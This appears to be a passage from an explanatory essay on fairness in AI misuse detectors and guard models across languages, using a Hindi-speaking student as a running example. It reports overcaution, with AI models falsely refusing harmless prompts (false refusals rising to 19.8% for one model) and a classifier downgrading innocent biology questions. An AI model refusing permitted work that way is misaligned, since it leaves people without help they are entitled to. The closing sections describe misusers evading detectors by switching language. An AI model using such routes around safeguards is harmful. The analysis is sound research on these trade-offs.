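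### Who pays for each mistake

A higher threshold for flagging Hindi text helps Hindi-speaking students, but it also helps people who use the service to write scam messages in Hindi. Most of the scammers' victims will also read Hindi, and some may be from the same families as the students. If the danger is a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere, so Hindi speakers would get most of the benefit of the higher threshold while everyone shared the risk.

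Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it. They advise developers to measure how a fix for false positives affects missed harm before considering it finished. They also cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's moderation systems failed to deal properly with content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia. A company that looked only at wrongly removed posts would not have found that failure.

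A guard model that flags nothing has no false positives, so ranking models by false-positive rate alone would put it first. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of guard models, therefore highlights low false-positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful text.

### Better examples and clearer rules

Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, although HaloGuard's balanced examples worked for Chinese but not for Hindi.

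Further safety training also had mixed results in *How I Aligned Your Model*. The researchers trained models on matched harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, then had them learn from comparisons of their own better and worse answers. On a test in 60 languages, false refusals fell from 10.3% to 6.3% for Apertus but rose from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo. Both models became far less likely to answer harmful prompts. A company that used the same data on a different model might therefore refuse innocent users more often.

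*IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model for Indian languages, has an F1 score of 0.88 across all its languages and 0.89 for English. The small difference is encouraging, but F1 doesn't separate false flags from missed harm. Its developers argue that the model is unlikely to produce too many false flags because it does about as well on users' prompts as on chatbots' answers. That doesn't follow, since a model could wrongly flag too many of both.

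Examples written by native speakers should help more than translated ones, because they include slang, mixed languages and Hindi typed in Latin letters. But collecting them is slow and expensive, and people have to spend their days writing or reading hateful and dangerous text. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, but Sabadin and colleagues report that the models tested on it still did much better in some languages than in others.

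Sometimes a company draws the line between harmful and harmless uses in the wrong place, as with Claude Fable 5's original biology classifier. For the August 2026 revision, Anthropic described harmless uses in detail in the classifier's rules and asked internal and external experts to comment. After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful questions and dual-use research.

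Users should now have much less trouble asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework. The 85% cut in biology downgrades is good evidence that changing what the classifiers flag can spare many innocent users. But that figure includes correct downgrades, and Anthropic didn't publish miss rates for the old and new classifiers.

Anthropic also gave no breakdown by language or region, so Hindi speakers may have benefited more or less than others. Suppose the old classifier downgraded 1,000 harmless questions in English and 100 in Hindi, and the new one downgrades 100 in English and 65 in Hindi. The total falls by 85%, but the reduction is 90% for English and only 35% for Hindi. Writing the harmless exceptions in English and testing them mostly on English questions could produce such a gap.

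### Translating prompts before the check

A service could also translate Asha's question into English and run its best English classifier on the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on toxic comments in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best original-language classifier that had not been trained on similar data. Where a classifier trained on similar data existed, translation had a higher AUC in only three of seven languages.

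Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation software, so it would help least in the languages whose speakers most need a remedy. Some language models also refused to translate toxic comments. Training a model specifically for translation largely stopped these refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard that translates text from 132 languages before judging it. It judged 97.2% of English texts correctly but only 70.4% of texts across all the languages, and they traced low scores in several languages to faulty translation. In Hindi it was right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama Guard 3, which reads Hindi directly. In French it was right 70% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama Guard 3.

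The good Hindi result may not hold for Asha's writing, because the test used machine translations of 500 English answers and the developers say the guard handles native slang poorly. A translator might turn an Indian student's joke about killing an exam into a threat, and an English classifier couldn't detect the error because it would receive only the translation. If the service used an outside translation company, that company would also see Asha's conversation.

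### Shared addresses and other proxies

Some regional gaps come from shared IP addresses rather than from what users write. The obvious remedy is to stop treating each address as one person. Cloudflare's classifier can recognise most carrier-grade NAT addresses, so a site could allow them more requests and let their bad scores expire sooner. An AI service can go further by counting requests per account instead of per address once users have logged in.

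At sign-up, a service can't rely on a user's account history because she has no account yet. If it allows 20 new accounts a day from any address, 500 students sharing an address will soon reach the limit. A higher limit would let them sign up, but anyone creating fake accounts from the same address could use it too, so the service would have to rely more on later checks. Cloudflare's study doesn't show how much extra abuse looser rules would allow.

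A service can also drop a signal that acts as a proxy for region. In the earlier payment example, ignoring mismatches between the card's country and the connection would mean that 1,990 genuine payments no longer get a closer look. The service would also lose a clue present in 200 of the 500 fraudulent payments, and the owners of the stolen cards would bear some of the resulting harm. Dropping the proxy may not close the gap, since Adobe's fraud model treated countries unequally even though country was not one of its inputs.

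It's often better to keep a signal but give it less weight in regions where honest people commonly trigger it. For example, VPN use could count for less in countries that block foreign newspapers. The company must then explicitly factor in each user's region, which could create legal problems.

### Building fairness into training

A company can tell a model to avoid unequal errors while it learns. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, study classifiers that maximise

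(1 − *α*) × accuracy − *α* × gap between groups

where *α* sets how much fairness counts. Suppose one model is 97% accurate with a gap of four percentage points in false-positive rates, and another is 96% accurate with a gap of one point. With *α* at 0.1 the first model scores higher, and with *α* at 0.5 the second does.

Under this formula, if two groups have false-positive rates of 2% and 6%, a model can close the gap by raising the first rate to 6%, which helps nobody. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a different goal of making the worst-off group's error rate as low as possible. Raising the better-off group's error rate does nothing to meet that goal.

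Retraining may also be unnecessary. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proved that for a broad class of fairness rules, the most accurate fair classifier takes the best possible risk score and applies a separate threshold to each group, sometimes with a random choice for people exactly at the threshold. A service that knows the language of every prompt could do this without changing the model. But small guard models' risk scores in Hindi are far from the best possible, so better training data matters more for them. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model also shows that a gap closed in tests can reopen in the other direction when the system is used on real applicants.

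### Reviewers who read the language

Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them, instead of letting the system act alone. A Hindi-speaking reviewer could see at once that Asha is revising for an exam.

Human review could burden the speakers who need it most. In the news test by Vangala and Navya, a person had to check 43% of Somali articles but under 8% of those in Nigerian Pidgin. If a chatbot sent conversations to reviewers at those rates, staff would read a Somali speaker's messages more than five times as often as a Pidgin speaker's. Somali speakers would get fewer wrong decisions, but they would wait longer and have less privacy. In a small language community, the reviewer might even know them.

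Reading the language doesn't guarantee a fair decision either, as the choices of DUO's staff showed.

### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

If a service can't tell whether Asha is dangerous, it could show her a warning, switch her to a weaker model or ask for identification instead of ignoring or banning her. The earlier rule for setting a threshold, which weighs the harm of a false flag against the harm of a miss, gives a separate threshold for each response. The table shows the results for invented harm values, on a scale where banning an innocent user does them 100 units of harm.

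| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is guilty | Chance of misuse that justifies it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Weaker model | 2 | 60 | 3% |
| Identity check | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 50% |

On these numbers, a service should be willing to switch models on fairly weak evidence, but should ban people only when they are at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A detector with a high false-positive rate in Hindi would then harm Asha much less, because most of its mistakes would lead to mild responses.

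However, the same response can harm some innocent users far more than others. An identity check amounts to a ban for a student who has no document the service accepts. If the check does her 100 units of harm instead of 10, the minimum chance of misuse that justifies it rises from 12.5% to 59%. A service could reduce this harm by accepting more kinds of document or offering another way to verify identity.

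Moving users to a weaker model may also lower answer quality more in some languages than in others. On OpenAI's general-knowledge test, the smaller version of its open safeguard model scored about two points below the larger one in Hindi and nearly eight points below it in Yoruba. If chat models differ in the same way, a downgrade would hurt a Yoruba speaker more than it would hurt Asha.

### Whether fairer rules are easier to exploit

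A common objection is that people who misuse a service will take advantage of any leniency. If one language has a higher threshold, they can write in that language, and if the rules are looser for shared addresses, they can look for one. Changing language is especially easy now that anyone can get a free translation. A threshold raised to protect innocent Hindi speakers could therefore attract misuse from people who don't speak Hindi, and the miss rate measured before the change would then understate how much misuse goes undetected.

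The objection has some theoretical support. Estornell and colleagues studied people who can, with some effort, alter their data to get a favourable decision. A classifier can equalise its treatment of two groups by becoming stricter and rejecting more of the group it used to favour. Many of the newly rejected people are close to the threshold and can easily alter their data to be accepted again, which reopens the gap. Under some conditions, the classifier adjusted for fairness ends up less fair than an ordinary one. The researchers often observed this reversal in experiments on several datasets.

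But in their simplest model, which uses a single score, the reversal happens only when the fair classifier is stricter than the ordinary one. A misuse detector that became fairer by flagging fewer innocent Hindi speakers would be more lenient. Their model also assumes that people can't lie about their group and that the classifier doesn't use it. Separate thresholds for each language break both assumptions, so we can't conclude from the result whether such thresholds are safe.

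Some kinds of fairness make manipulation less rewarding. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that the more consistently a classifier treats similar people alike, the less they gain by altering their data. A tiny change can move a user from a ban to full access if the system has a single sharp threshold, but if it has a range of responses, the same change might only move them from an identity check to a weaker model.

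The objection also has less force against remedies that make a detector more accurate. Improving a classifier's accuracy in Hindi would probably help it catch more harmful Hindi requests, and wouldn't create a more lenient language for people to exploit. The objection is strongest against raising the flagging threshold for a language the classifier handles poorly, because the service then lets more harmful requests through in return for fewer false flags, and anyone can choose to write in that language.
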